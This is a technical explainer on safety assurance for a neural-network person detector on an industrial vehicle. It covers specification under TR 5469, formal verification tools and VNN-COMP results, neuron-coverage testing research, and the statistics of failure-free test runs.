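The five postconditions for the stop rule fit on half a page, and a prover can check the code against them. The equivalent requirement for the network that supplies "near" would be "detect every person within 2 m". People understand that requirement, but nobody can translate it into rules about pixel brightness. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, gives the same example and raises the question of how to define every case of a pedestrian, such as somebody in a wheelchair. The definition would also have to cover people kneeling behind a pallet with one arm showing, and people carrying a door. If anyone could write the complete rules, a programmer could code them and the manufacturer wouldn't need a network.

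According to TR 5469, developers of a learned model replace the formal specification with their choice of training data and of the loss function, which scores the network's errors during training. A mistake in the data therefore acts like a mistake in the requirements. If the people who label the training images miss every crouching person, the network learns to treat crouching people as background, even though no reviewer approved that rule.

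In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017), Cheng, Diehl and colleagues describe a network's specification as a combination of this implicit knowledge and explicit rules, such as traffic rules. They studied a network that suggests motorway manoeuvres. Before verifying it, they checked that the training data contained no examples of the dangerous manoeuvre they wanted to rule out.

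### What can take the place of a full specification

A stated operational domain limits the conditions the network has to handle. TR 5469 recommends bounding it as precisely as possible, either as a range of inputs or as a profile of real-world use. A site manager can understand and maintain a profile of use such as "indoors, in light of 50 to 1,000 lux". If the domain is a range of inputs, such as "average image brightness from 30 to 220", a monitor can check it while the vehicle is driving. Someone on site has to enforce each exclusion, for example by keeping the vehicle out of the washing bay if the domain excludes steam.

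Measurable detection limits are another substitute. They come from standards for protective sensors, such as IEC 61496, which covers light curtains and similar devices, and IEC TS 62998-1 (misprinted as 62988-1 in TR 5469). Under these standards, a team can turn "detect a person" into a requirement that a set number of pixels or measurement samples return a value within a stated tolerance, whatever technology produces them. Suppose the vehicle's camera has a 90° view and produces images 640 pixels wide. At 2 m it sees a strip 4 m wide, so an arm 10 cm across covers 16 pixels. The team could require at least 12 of those pixels to return a distance within 5 cm of the true one.

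A plain cylinder works well as the test object for a network that measures the distance to any object, like the one on TR 5469's warehouse robot, because that network doesn't have to recognize people. This vehicle has to drive right up to pallets, so its network must distinguish people from goods, which a cylinder can't test. A clothed mannequin can be used instead, but a good result then applies only to people who look enough like the mannequin.

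The team can also write constraints that must hold for every input in a stated range. Cheng and colleagues required that their network never output a high leftward speed when another vehicle is on the left. A tool can prove that the network follows such a rule, but the proof doesn't show how well the network drives otherwise.

### Requirements on the data

TR 5469 derives four criteria for the data from the hazard analysis:

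| Criterion | For the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Every safety-relevant scenario has data | There are images of people stepping out from between shelves |
| The test data cover all reasonable variations of it | They step out from the left and right, in bright and dim light |
| Each variation has enough data, and diverse data | The images show many different people, not one colleague photographed 500 times |
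| Results are stable when an input changes in ways a human would ignore | A slightly darker image of the same person gives the same result |

The number of variations grows quickly. If the team distinguishes three levels of light, four postures, three kinds of clothing, three distance bands, and whether the person is fully or partly visible, there are 216 combinations. For requirements of medium strictness, TR 5469 suggests pair-wise coverage, in which every pair of values appears together at least once. There are 89 such pairs, and 12 well-chosen combinations contain all of them.

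Pair-wise coverage can miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions combine, such as a crouching person, dark clothing and dim light. TR 5469 mentions triple-wise coverage for stricter requirements. It doesn't link its low, medium and high grades to SILs, so the team has to agree on the grade with its assessor.

The labelling policy comes closest to a written definition of "person". It has to specify, for example, whether a hand visible above a pallet counts. In TR 5469's example from the car industry, two people label each image independently and a third labels a random 10%. If the first two often disagree about hands above pallets, the policy is too vague.

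Changing the data to meet one requirement can also affect the others, whereas a programmer can usually add a rule for wheelchairs without touching the other rules. If the team adds 5,000 images of wheelchair users and retrains the network, all the weights may change, and the network may get worse at detecting people who are crouching. The team therefore has to check every requirement again after each retraining.

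### A specification for the person detector

In this version of the vehicle, each of the two cameras has its own network that reports the distance to the nearest person, and a very small third network combines the two distances. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any standard.

| Line | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The vehicle works indoors on level floors at up to 2 m/s, in light of 50 to 1,000 lux, without steam or smoke | Tested with a light meter and speed log; argued that no important condition is missing |
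| P2 | "Person" means anyone standing, crouching, sitting or carrying a load, with at least a quarter of the body visible | Argued |
| P3 | Each camera's network finds a clothed mannequin 1 to 2 m tall, 0.3 to 4 m away, in at least 99% of images for every posture and light level | Tested |
| P4 | The reported distance is never too long, and at most 0.4 m too short | Tested, so "never" covers only the images tried |
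| P5 | The vehicle misses at most 3 in 100 million of the people it meets | Argued from tests and assumptions |
| P6 | Every pair of data attributes appears in at least 500 training images | Tested by counting; argued that these are the right attributes |
| P7 | If either camera reports 2 m or less, the combined distance is 2 m or less | Proved |
| P8 | In each of 1,000 reference images with a person, changing every pixel by up to 1 brightness level out of 255 does not remove the detection | Proved, one image at a time |

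The tolerance in P4 is one-sided because a distance that is too long makes the vehicle brake too late, while one that is too short only makes it brake early.

P5 is stricter than the one miss in ten million that SIL 2 would allow if the hardware never failed. If the camera, controller and brake together account for 7 × 10⁻⁷ of the permitted 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, 3 × 10⁻⁷ remains for the networks, or 3 misses in 100 million at ten people an hour. Demonstrating such a rate takes so much testing that the team will also have to rely on assumptions.

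P2 and P5 matter most to the person in front of the vehicle, but the team can only argue that they hold, not prove it. P7 covers arithmetic after the detection, and P8 covers changes too small for anyone to see. An assessor who reads "formally verified" in a supplier's brochure should ask which lines of the specification the proof covers.

### How a tool proves a property

A verification tool needs a network with fixed weights, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. It then tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region, or to find a counterexample.

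The network for P7 has only three neurons. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs, and the most common type, called ReLU, replaces a negative sum with zero. If p and q are the distances from the two cameras, the network calculates:

```
h1 = max(0, p − q)
h2 = max(0, p)
combined = h2 − h1
```

This gives the smaller of the two distances. One line of ordinary code would do the same and would be the better choice on a real vehicle, but the network is small enough to check by hand.

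Suppose the first camera reports a person between 1 and 4 m away, and the second reports a distance between 1 and 2 m. The tool has to show that the combined distance is at most 2 m. It starts by bounding each neuron. The difference p − q lies between −1 and 3, so h1 lies between 0 and 3, and h2 lies between 1 and 4. The combined distance therefore lies between 1 − 3 = −2 and 4 − 0 = 4.

An upper bound of 4 doesn't prove the property, but it doesn't disprove it either, because no input produces that value. For h2 to be 4, p must be 4, and then h1 is at least 2. The bounds are too loose because they treat h1 and h2 as unrelated, although both depend on p.

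The tool can split the region according to whether h1 is active:

- If p ≥ q, then h1 = p − q, and the combined distance is p − (p − q) = q, which is at most 2.
- If p < q, then h1 = 0, and the combined distance is p, which is less than q and so less than 2.

The property holds in both cases, so it is proved for every pair of distances in the region. In the opposite situation, where the person is in view of the first camera, the proof needs no split into cases. Here h2 is at most 2 and h1 is never negative, so the combined distance cannot exceed 2.

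Training rarely produces such round weights. Suppose the last line were h2 − 0.9 × h1. When p ≥ q, the combined distance is then 0.1p + 0.9q, which reaches 2.2 at p = 4 and q = 2. The tool would report this as a counterexample, because the vehicle drives on when the second camera detects someone at 2 m and the first reports nobody closer than 4 m. The team could retrain the network, or keep it and raise the threshold in the stop code to 2.2 m.

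Each split doubles the number of cases, so 300 neurons could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Tools avoid most of these cases by using formulas as bounds instead of plain ranges. In the first network, h1 is always at least p − q, so the combined distance is at most p − (p − q) = q, which completes the proof without any split.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs are a few physical quantities that an engineer can write rules about. Researchers defined ten properties, giving 186 combinations of network and property to check. Proofs originally took between seconds and days, and some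 never finished.

Cheng and colleagues had similar trouble in 2017 with motorway networks that had 84 inputs and, judging by their labels, four layers of 10 to 60 neurons. Finding the highest sideways speed that a network could output towards an occupied lane took 5 seconds for the smallest network and 3.7 hours for the second largest. The search on the largest ran out of time, but the tool proved in about three hours that this network would never output more than 3 m/s. A team can therefore save time by checking whether a limit holds instead of finding the exact maximum.

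The maximum ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 m/s across the networks that finished, although Cheng and colleagues trained them all on the same data. They report that some networks satisfied the safety rule and others didn't, so a proof applies to one particular set of weights.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports how much faster the tools have become. Three of them solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, completed many of the proofs in about two seconds each.

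In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. Of these, 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. It had solved 2,575 the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), but on a different set of problems. The 94% also owes a lot to easy material, since nearly a third of the problems concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 weights. The tool's results varied widely between benchmarks:

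| Benchmark | Weights per network | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photos in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

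Whether the tool can prove a property depends on more than the network's size. It proved every property of the largest network, where some of the problems let only one pixel vary, but none for the much smaller traffic-sign networks. Two of those three networks recognise over 95% of German signs correctly, so high accuracy in ordinary tests does not rule out counterexamples.

TR 5469 calls formal proof hardly possible for a whole AI application because the executable code is so large. Size does matter, but for a person detector the greater obstacle is that nobody can write down the property to prove. On semi-formal methods, TR 5469 points out that nearly every machine-learning paper contains block diagrams of its network. These diagrams don't supply the missing property, because they specify the network's layers and not what the network must detect.

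### Checking the verification tools

A verification tool is a T2 tool under Part 3 because an error in it could hide a fault in the network. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong answers or invalid counterexamples from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN. They count none from Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

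On the image transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Nobody found a counterexample to any of the properties, but the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so it was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. A team should not choose its tool by the number of proofs it reports.

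Rounding causes a different kind of error, because many tools reason about exact numbers while the vehicle's processor rounds every result. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated the property on one kind of hardware but not on another. In 2026 the organisers therefore specified a single version of the software that checked counterexamples, but they concede that borderline cases still depend on numerical details. Research had long neglected this kind of problem. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 papers against the properties in IEC 61508-3 and found none that focused on a precisely defined testing configuration.

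For P7 and P8, the team can run two independently developed tools and replay every counterexample on the vehicle's own controller. It should also leave a margin, for example by proving a limit of 1.99 m where it needs 2 m. It would be better if the tools output proofs that a small separate checker could verify, as proof assistants do for code. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal for the competition.

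### Why robustness is not the same as detecting people

Most of the image properties in the competition concern robustness, as P8 does. The tool takes an image that the network classifies correctly and tries to prove that no small change to the pixels alters the result. One benchmark uses a reduced version of the object detector YOLO on images of 52 × 52 pixels. The property holds if at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the object after every permitted change. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 images.

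These proofs are useful against sensor noise. Where requirements are strict, TR 5469 suggests measuring the largest change a network can tolerate. But a network that reports a person in every image would satisfy P8, and so would one that detects the people in the 1,000 reference images and nobody else.

The regions are also tiny compared with ordinary changes in camera images of a warehouse. At 2 m, one pixel of the vehicle's camera covers about 6 mm. If somebody in a dark jacket in front of a pale wall moves 1 cm to the side, some pixels at the edge of the jacket may change by 140 brightness levels. P8 allows a change of one level, so the new image is far outside the region the proof covers, although a human would see the same scene.

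The MetaRoom benchmark defines its regions by camera movement instead, which is closer to what a vehicle needs. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties, but each property covers a movement of only about 0.01 mm in either direction, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A vehicle moving at 2 m/s travels 0.01 mm in 5 millionths of a second. Since each proof covers about 0.02 mm in total, the team would need about 100,000 proofs to cover a 2 m approach to one person in one pose in front of one background.

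Training a network to tolerate larger changes in its input lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list networks with the same architecture, trained on the same small photos to tolerate different amounts of change. The one trained for changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255 classified 84% of ordinary images correctly, while the one trained for 8 levels classified only 57% correctly. A vehicle whose detector lost that much accuracy would be more dangerous, even if more properties of the detector had been proved.

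Another benchmark uses a second network to generate the images. This generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and the tool has to prove that the network under test estimates the distance correctly across a small range. The range is in physical quantities such as distance instead of pixel values, so the property resembles P4. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. Even a complete set of proofs would cover only the scenes that the generator can draw, which would exclude people crouching behind pallets if it was not trained on them.

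## Testing a learned model with coverage measures and failure-free runs

A proof about a person detector covers only tiny regions around particular images, so most of the evidence that it detects people must come from tests. For ordinary code, the team would check whether its tests meet the structural coverage targets in Table B.2, but a neural network can meet all of those targets after almost no testing.

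### Why code coverage says little about a network

The slides *testing DNN* write a neuron as a short program, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
u = bias
for each input:  u = u + weight × input
v = 0
if u > 0:  v = u
```

The last two lines are the ReLU step, which leaves the neuron either on or off. Everything the network has learned about people is in the weights, which are data. No statement or branch deals with crouching people, so no coverage tool can show that the tests left them out.

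Some networks replace the "if" with a smooth curve such as the arctangent, so the program runs straight through without branching. Cheng and colleagues point out that a single test then satisfies MC/DC. That test, which could be a picture of an empty aisle, also covers 100% of statements and branches.

With ReLU, every neuron contains an "if". The code usually runs the same "if" for all of them, so one image will almost certainly take it both ways. A stricter tool could count each neuron's "if" separately. Cheng and colleagues call MC/DC intractable in that case, because the branching possibilities grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But each "if" has only one condition, so MC/DC, taken literally, only requires each neuron to be on in one test and off in another. The exponential growth is in the combinations of on and off across neurons. A hundred neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns,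 or about 10³⁰, and a machine running a million tests a second would need 40 million billion years to try them all. Some patterns are impossible, but nobody could test even a minute fraction of the rest.

*DeepXplore* (2017) showed the problem on fifteen networks, including image classifiers and malware detectors. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to execute every line of each network's Python code.

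The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 makes the same comment on all four coverage rows of Table B.2. It accepts the measures for the libraries and for the program code that defines the model, although they reveal less about that code than about ordinary software. It also warns that covering the input space adequately can be difficult. Elsewhere it explains that most learned models lack the rough correspondence between the structure of the problem and the structure of the program that ordinary software has. For example, the stop rule mentions a sensor fault, and the ordinary code for it has a condition called "fault".

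The vehicle's team should still measure code coverage of the inference engine, because an untested branch might handle, for example, a truncated image. The test report should label the result as evidence about the engine.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Researchers have proposed measuring test coverage over neurons instead of lines and branches. *DeepXplore* introduced the first such measure, neuron coverage. *DeepGauge* (2018) refined it, using the lowest and highest outputs each neuron produces on the training data.

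| Measure | What the tests must do |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Push each neuron's output above a chosen threshold at least once |
| k-multisection coverage | Reach each of k equal sections of the neuron's training range |
| Boundary coverage | Push the output below the training range and above it |
| Strong activation coverage | Push the output above the training range |
| Top-k coverage | Make each neuron one of the k most active in its layer |
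| Sign-sign coverage | Show that a neuron can switch a neuron in the next layer on its own |

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts MC/DC to produce the measure in the last row. A neuron in one layer serves as the condition, and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. Two tests cover the pair if, from one test to the other, the condition neuron switches between on and off, every other neuron in its layer stays on or off as before, and the decision neuron also switches.

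A network can also change its answer without any neuron switching. Sun and colleagues therefore added three variants that accept a large change in value instead of a switch in the condition neuron, the decision neuron or both. The developer has to define "large". In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's value to at least double in one variant and to grow fivefold in another, and they acknowledge that these choices were experimental.

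#### A worked example

The three-neuron network from the proof of P7 takes the distances p and q from the two cameras and finds the smaller one. With a small change to its last line, it decides whether to stop:

```
h1 = max(0, p − q)
h2 = max(0, p)
score = 2 − h2 + h1        (stop if the score is 0 or more)
```

Suppose training used distances between 1 and 4 m from each camera. The last column shows a badly trained version, in which the weight on h1 is 0.9 instead of 1.

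| Test | p | q | h1 | h2 | Score | Required result | Score with weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 | Stop | 0.75 |
| B | 3.5 | 4 | 0 | 3.5 | −1.5 | No stop | −1.5 |
| C | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Stop | 0.85 |
| D | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Stop | 0.5 |
| E | 4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4 | 0.1 | Stop | **−0.11** |

With a threshold of zero, test A alone gives 100% neuron coverage, since h1, h2 and the score are all positive.

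For multisection coverage with k = 3, h1 has the sections 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3, and h2 has 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. Tests A and B together reach three of the six sections. Test C adds two more, and test D reaches the last one.

Sign-sign coverage has two pairs to cover, h1 with the score and h2 with the score. Between tests A and B, h1 switches off, h2 stays on and the score turns negative, which covers the first pair. No test can cover the second, because h2 would have to switch off, which would require a negative distance. The highest possible result is therefore 50%, and someone has to work out why the second pair cannot be covered.

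The badly trained version passes tests A to D, with the same coverage on all three measures. In test E, which is close to the counterexample from the proof of P7, the vehicle drives on with a person at 1.9 m, which exposes the wrong weight. A tester would find this failure by reading the requirement and trying a distance just inside 2 m on one camera while the other has a clear view, but none of the three coverage measures gives a reason to add that test.

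### Whether neuron coverage predicts fault finding

#### The first claims

*DeepXplore* offered some evidence that neurons correspond to features worth testing. In a digit recogniser with 268 neurons, an image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, compared with 46 for two images of different digits. Neuron coverage also varied between test sets where code coverage did not. Ten inputs executed every line of code but covered at most 34% of the neurons in any network, and at most 1.5% in the networks that classify photographs.

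The tool described in *DeepXplore* searches for inputs on which several networks built for the same task disagree. When the search also tried to raise neuron coverage, the inputs it generated were more varied, but it found fewer disagreements in all three experiments (in one, 776 instead of 871). *DeepXplore* argues that the number of disagreements is a poor measure of quality because many can share one cause. That is reasonable, but it leaves the variety of the inputs as the only support for the claim that coverage helps to find faults.

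Sun and colleagues trained ten digit recognisers to at least 97% accuracy and generated pairs of tests for them. The tests reached 87% to 100% sign-sign coverage, and 6% to 19% of the pairs exposed a fault, meaning an adversarial example, an image changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. They also reached high neuron coverage with a few harmless inputs, and took this as an argument for their own stricter measure.

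#### The objections of 2019 and 2020

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offered a different explanation for such results. Adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that the coverage measures define, while natural images are sparse in it. A program that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find them whether or not it also raises coverage, so the results are probably due to the search. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title.

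Results from 2020 were less favourable to neuron coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks* generated test suites designed to raise it. Suites with higher coverage detected fewer defects, contained less natural images and skewed the networks' outputs towards particular answers. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* checked sign-sign coverage on 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. The correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial images. Five simpler measures showed no meaningful positive correlation either. The sign-sign result covers only one network and one kind of attack, because the measure took too much computation to apply more widely.

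#### Recent results

Researchers still proposed new measures. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen published between 2017 and 2024. One of the most prominent, Neural Coverage (2023), measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread instead of counting neurons.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure can fall when a team adds tests. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the first two tests are still in the suite. The measure's inventors ignored any test that lowers the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues measured differences of up to 10.42% from order alone. The measure also has no maximum, so a team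 cannot tell from it when it has tested enough.

They also defend coverage against some of its critics. They argue that coverage and fault detection are different, since a suite of only difficult inputs may find many faults and still leave most normal cases untested. The same is true of ordinary code, where coverage is useful mainly for finding what the tests missed. But a programmer can read an uncovered line and decide what test would reach it. If the tool reports that neuron 4,812 never switched on, the vehicle's team usually cannot tell what kind of person or scene to photograph.

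In *Antidote or Placebo* (October 2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested seven coverage measures on transformer language models. They altered some texts to make the model err and added harmless noise to others. The texts that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones, so nearly all of the gain came from the inputs being new. The measures were better at recognising variety, correctly ranking test suites by the spread of their inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and by the balance between categories in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more inputs that fooled the model, by 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction.

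Almost all of this research uses adversarial examples as its faults, but the vehicle's team worries more about missing a crouching worker in a dark jacket. The studies therefore do not show directly that neuron coverage fails to find such misses, though *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives a reason to expect it to fail. High coverage shows that the tests exercised the features the network learned in training, which may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. If neither set contains a crouching worker, the network may have no neuron that responds to one, and the tests can reach 100% coverage without such an image.

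The team could reasonably use neuron coverage to compare how varied two candidate test sets are. The team should not set a coverage percentage as a pass mark, and an assessor should give little weight to one set by a supplier.

### Covering the input space

Developers can instead measure how much of the vehicle's operating environment the tests cover. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl note that measures based on a network's structure take a lot of work when developers keep retraining it. A list of lighting levels and postures to test stays the same after retraining. Byun and colleagues recommend using both kinds of measure together.

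The data requirements for the person detector already distinguish 216 combinations of light, posture, clothing, distance and visibility. Coverage of the test set can be measured as the share of these combinations with at least one test or, less strictly, as the share of pairs of values with at least one test. Testers can see from each missing combination exactly what to photograph, for example a crouching, partly hidden person in dark clothing, in dim light, 1 to 2 m away.

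The tests can miss failures if the list of attributes is incomplete. If nobody thought of reflective floors, the tests can cover all 216 combinations using only matt concrete. The categories may also be too wide. If every "dim" image was taken at 100 lux, the tests would miss a failure that occurs only between 50 and 60 lux. TR 5469 suggests drawing attributes from published hazard lists, failures of similar systems, and brainstorming with users. For the vehicle, those users would include the night shift.

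Kim and colleagues describe a method, Input Domain Coverage, that does not need a hand-written list. A second network learns to compress each image into a short series of numbers from which it can rebuild the image. The tester then checks how many combinations of those numbers the tests include. Kim and colleagues report that this coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. However, the numbers may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, and a network trained on images without wheelchairs may not represent wheelchairs at all.

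#### From images to scenarios

Single images cannot show whether the vehicle stops in time. Testing that requires scenarios, such as a person stepping out from between two shelves 3 m ahead while the vehicle is turning. The speed, the angle and the moment at which the person appears are then further attributes to combine.

Running thousands of such scenarios with mannequins would be slow, so TR 5469 recommends simulation for breadth and physical tests to check the simulator. A simulator also provides each person's exact position, which removes labelling errors, and it can inject faults such as a frozen camera. The team has to show that simulated results also hold in the warehouse. It might run 200 scenarios both in simulation and with physical mannequins, then compare the distances at which the network first detects the mannequin. If the network detects it half a metre farther away in simulation,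 thousands of simulated stops are weak evidence of safe stopping in the warehouse.

#### Coverage and frequency call for different test sets

A test set built for coverage contains many rare cases, but estimating how often the vehicle will fail requires cases in their real proportions. Suppose 1% of the people the vehicle meets are crouching, and the network misses 5% of crouching people and 0.1% of everyone else. It will then miss about 0.15% of people in service. It would miss 2.55% on a test set in which half the people are crouching, and 0.1% on a test set with no crouching people.

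The team can keep two test sets, or use one and weight each result by how common its conditions are. Either way, someone has to find out how often people crouch in that warehouse. The weights also don't account for differences in risk between workers. Missing 5% of crouching people is unacceptable for a worker who spends the day crouching at the bottom shelf, even if crouching is rare in the warehouse overall.

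### What a failure-free run supports

Part 3 calls the statistical approach probabilistic testing, and TR 5469 considers it applicable to AI. It asks for a target probability, a defined test set for measuring it, and a systematic specification of the set's contents.

The mathematics starts from an unknown probability p that the network fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is:

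(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, because e⁻³ is 0.0498. If p were larger than 3/n, a clean run of n trials would happen less than one time in twenty. After such a run, the team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that:

p < 3/n

For 10,000 independent images without a miss, the limit is 3 in 10,000 per image. If the team spreads those images evenly over the 216 combinations, each gets about 46. If the model misses nothing in one combination, the team can conclude only that the miss rate there is below about 6%, even though input-space coverage is complete.

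The number of failure-free hours required for a given hourly failure rate is 3 divided by that rate. The table assumes that every miss is dangerous, that the vehicle meets ten people an hour, and that a fleet of a hundred vehicles runs half a million hours a year.

| Limit to support | Failure-free hours | Encounters | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1: 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 3 million | 7 months |
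| SIL 2: 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million | 30 million | 6 years |
| SIL 3: 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 300 million | 60 years |

These are the most lenient figures for each level, and they leave nothing for hardware failures. Showing that the detector meets requirement P5, at most 3 misses in 100 million people, takes 100 million encounters without a miss, or twenty years. A million encounters without a miss support a claim of only 3 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is outside the SIL 1 band. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that there is no SIL 0 below it.

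A single miss during the run raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the SIL 2 claim would then need 47 million encounters. The team has to fix n in advance and report every run. A network that misses one person in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 trials without a miss. If the team keeps testing it on new sets of 30,000, the chance of at least one run without a miss rises to 64% within twenty attempts.

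### When the calculation stops being valid

#### Trials that are not independent

At ten images a second, a camera records 10,000 images in under 17 minutes. If the vehicle met twenty people in that time, the team has closer to twenty trials than 10,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 14%, not 0.03%. Counting encounters instead of images helps, but encounters overlap too. Thirty million encounters in one warehouse may involve the same 200 employees in the same orange vests, and so provide little evidence about how the model handles a visitor in a grey coat.

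#### A failure probability that changes

The formula also assumes that p is constant. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* states that in a Bernoulli process, the standard model for repeated trials, the failure probability stays the same over the product's service life, however many demands there are. But conditions in a warehouse change, since the site may install new lights or switch to dark winter uniforms, and dust gradually collects on the lens. TR 5469 warns that training data are biased towards the conditions at the time of training, and it recommends monitoring performance in service.

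The same chapter separates this probability from IEC's average probability of failure on demand, which mainly concerns hardware. According to *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), the IEC figure accounts for diagnostics and periodic proof tests. A proof test can reveal a stuck relay, which a technician can then replace. Proof testing doesn't help with a network that misses people in grey coats, so it doesn't justify lowering the estimate of the network's miss rate.

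#### Retraining

Since retraining may change every weight, the new network starts with no failure-free hours of its own. If the manufacturer releases a new version every three months, the fleet runs each version for 125,000 hours. That supports a claim of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which falls short of SIL 1 however many years the fleet has been running.

Recordings can recover much of the loss. If the vehicles stored the images from each encounter, the team can run the new network on all of them in a few days. The team must keep those recordings out of the training data. It also must not use them to choose between candidate networks, because the chosen network may be the best only on these particular recordings. Replay can't show how the vehicle would have moved if the new network had braked earlier.

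### Reducing the number of trials

The team first needs a safe way to collect encounters. It can let the laser control the vehicle while the network runs alongside, disconnected from the brake, and have a person review every disagreement. This also reveals misses, which the network doesn't report. TR 5469 calls this kind of comparison back-to-back testing and warns that it is likely to fail if both systems learned from the same data. The laser wasn't trained on data, but it can't detect a person lying on the floor, so the comparison won't reveal when the network misses that person too.

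If an assessor accepts that earlier results are relevant and worth m failure-free trials, the limit becomes 3/(n + m). To halve the number of new encounters needed at SIL 2, the earlier results must be worth 15 million encounters, so a good score on 10,000 laboratory images makes almost no difference. Conventional software has an advantage because an assessor can be fairly sure that the short stop program contains no dangerous fault, but cannot reasonably believe that a person detector will never miss anyone.

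A second channel could reduce the testing needed much further. Suppose the vehicle stops if either the laser or the network detects a person. The SIL 2 limit allows one missed person in 10 million. If the laser misses one in 10,000, the network misses one in 1,000, and the misses are independent, the two together just meet the limit. To support each rate with 95% confidence, the laser needs 30,000 encounters without a miss and the network needs 3,000, instead of 30 million. The confidence that both rates hold is then at least 90%.

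The laser and the network may not fail independently, so the team must measure how often the network misses people whom the laser has already missed. To show that this rate is below one in 1,000, the team needs 3,000 failure-free trials with such people. If the laser misses one person in 10,000, those trials would take 30 million ordinary encounters to collect. Dividing the problem in two therefore does not reduce the testing unless the team can find these cases faster. It could stage them with mannequins that lie on the floor or wear material that reflects little laser light, but the result would cover only the causes of laser misses that somebody had thought of. The research literature offers little help, as none of the 83 studies that Zhang and Li reviewed focused on defence against common cause failure.

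## Tracing requirements to data, training and model weights

Suppose a person detector fails a test because it misses people in wheelchairs. If the detector were ordinary code, the team could use its trace table to get from the failed test to a function, then read that function. With a neural network, the links lead from the requirement to a set of images, then to a training run, and then to a file of several million weights. No single weight implements the wheelchair requirement, so the team can't trace a weight back to the requirement that justifies it.

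### Where the chain breaks

Training adjusts each weight to reduce the total error over all the images. Suppose the other weights are fixed, and the ideal value of one weight w is 0.8 for an image of a wheelchair user and 0.4 for an image of a crouching person. The total error might be:

error = (w − 0.8)² + (w − 0.4)²

Training settles on 0.6, which is ideal for neither image. If the team adds a second wheelchair image with the same ideal value as the first, the weight moves to 0.67, which also changes the network's result for the crouching person, although that image hasn't changed. A real network can usually fit both images better, but its requirements still share weights. The only explanation a reviewer can get for any particular weight's value is that it helped to reduce the total error.

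Annex A of TR 5469 gives a more optimistic impression. Its tables contain 14 rows on traceability, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text marks 13 of them as applicable to AI without reservation. The exception is the link from system safety requirements to software safety requirements, because it is difficult to define every kind of pedestrian.

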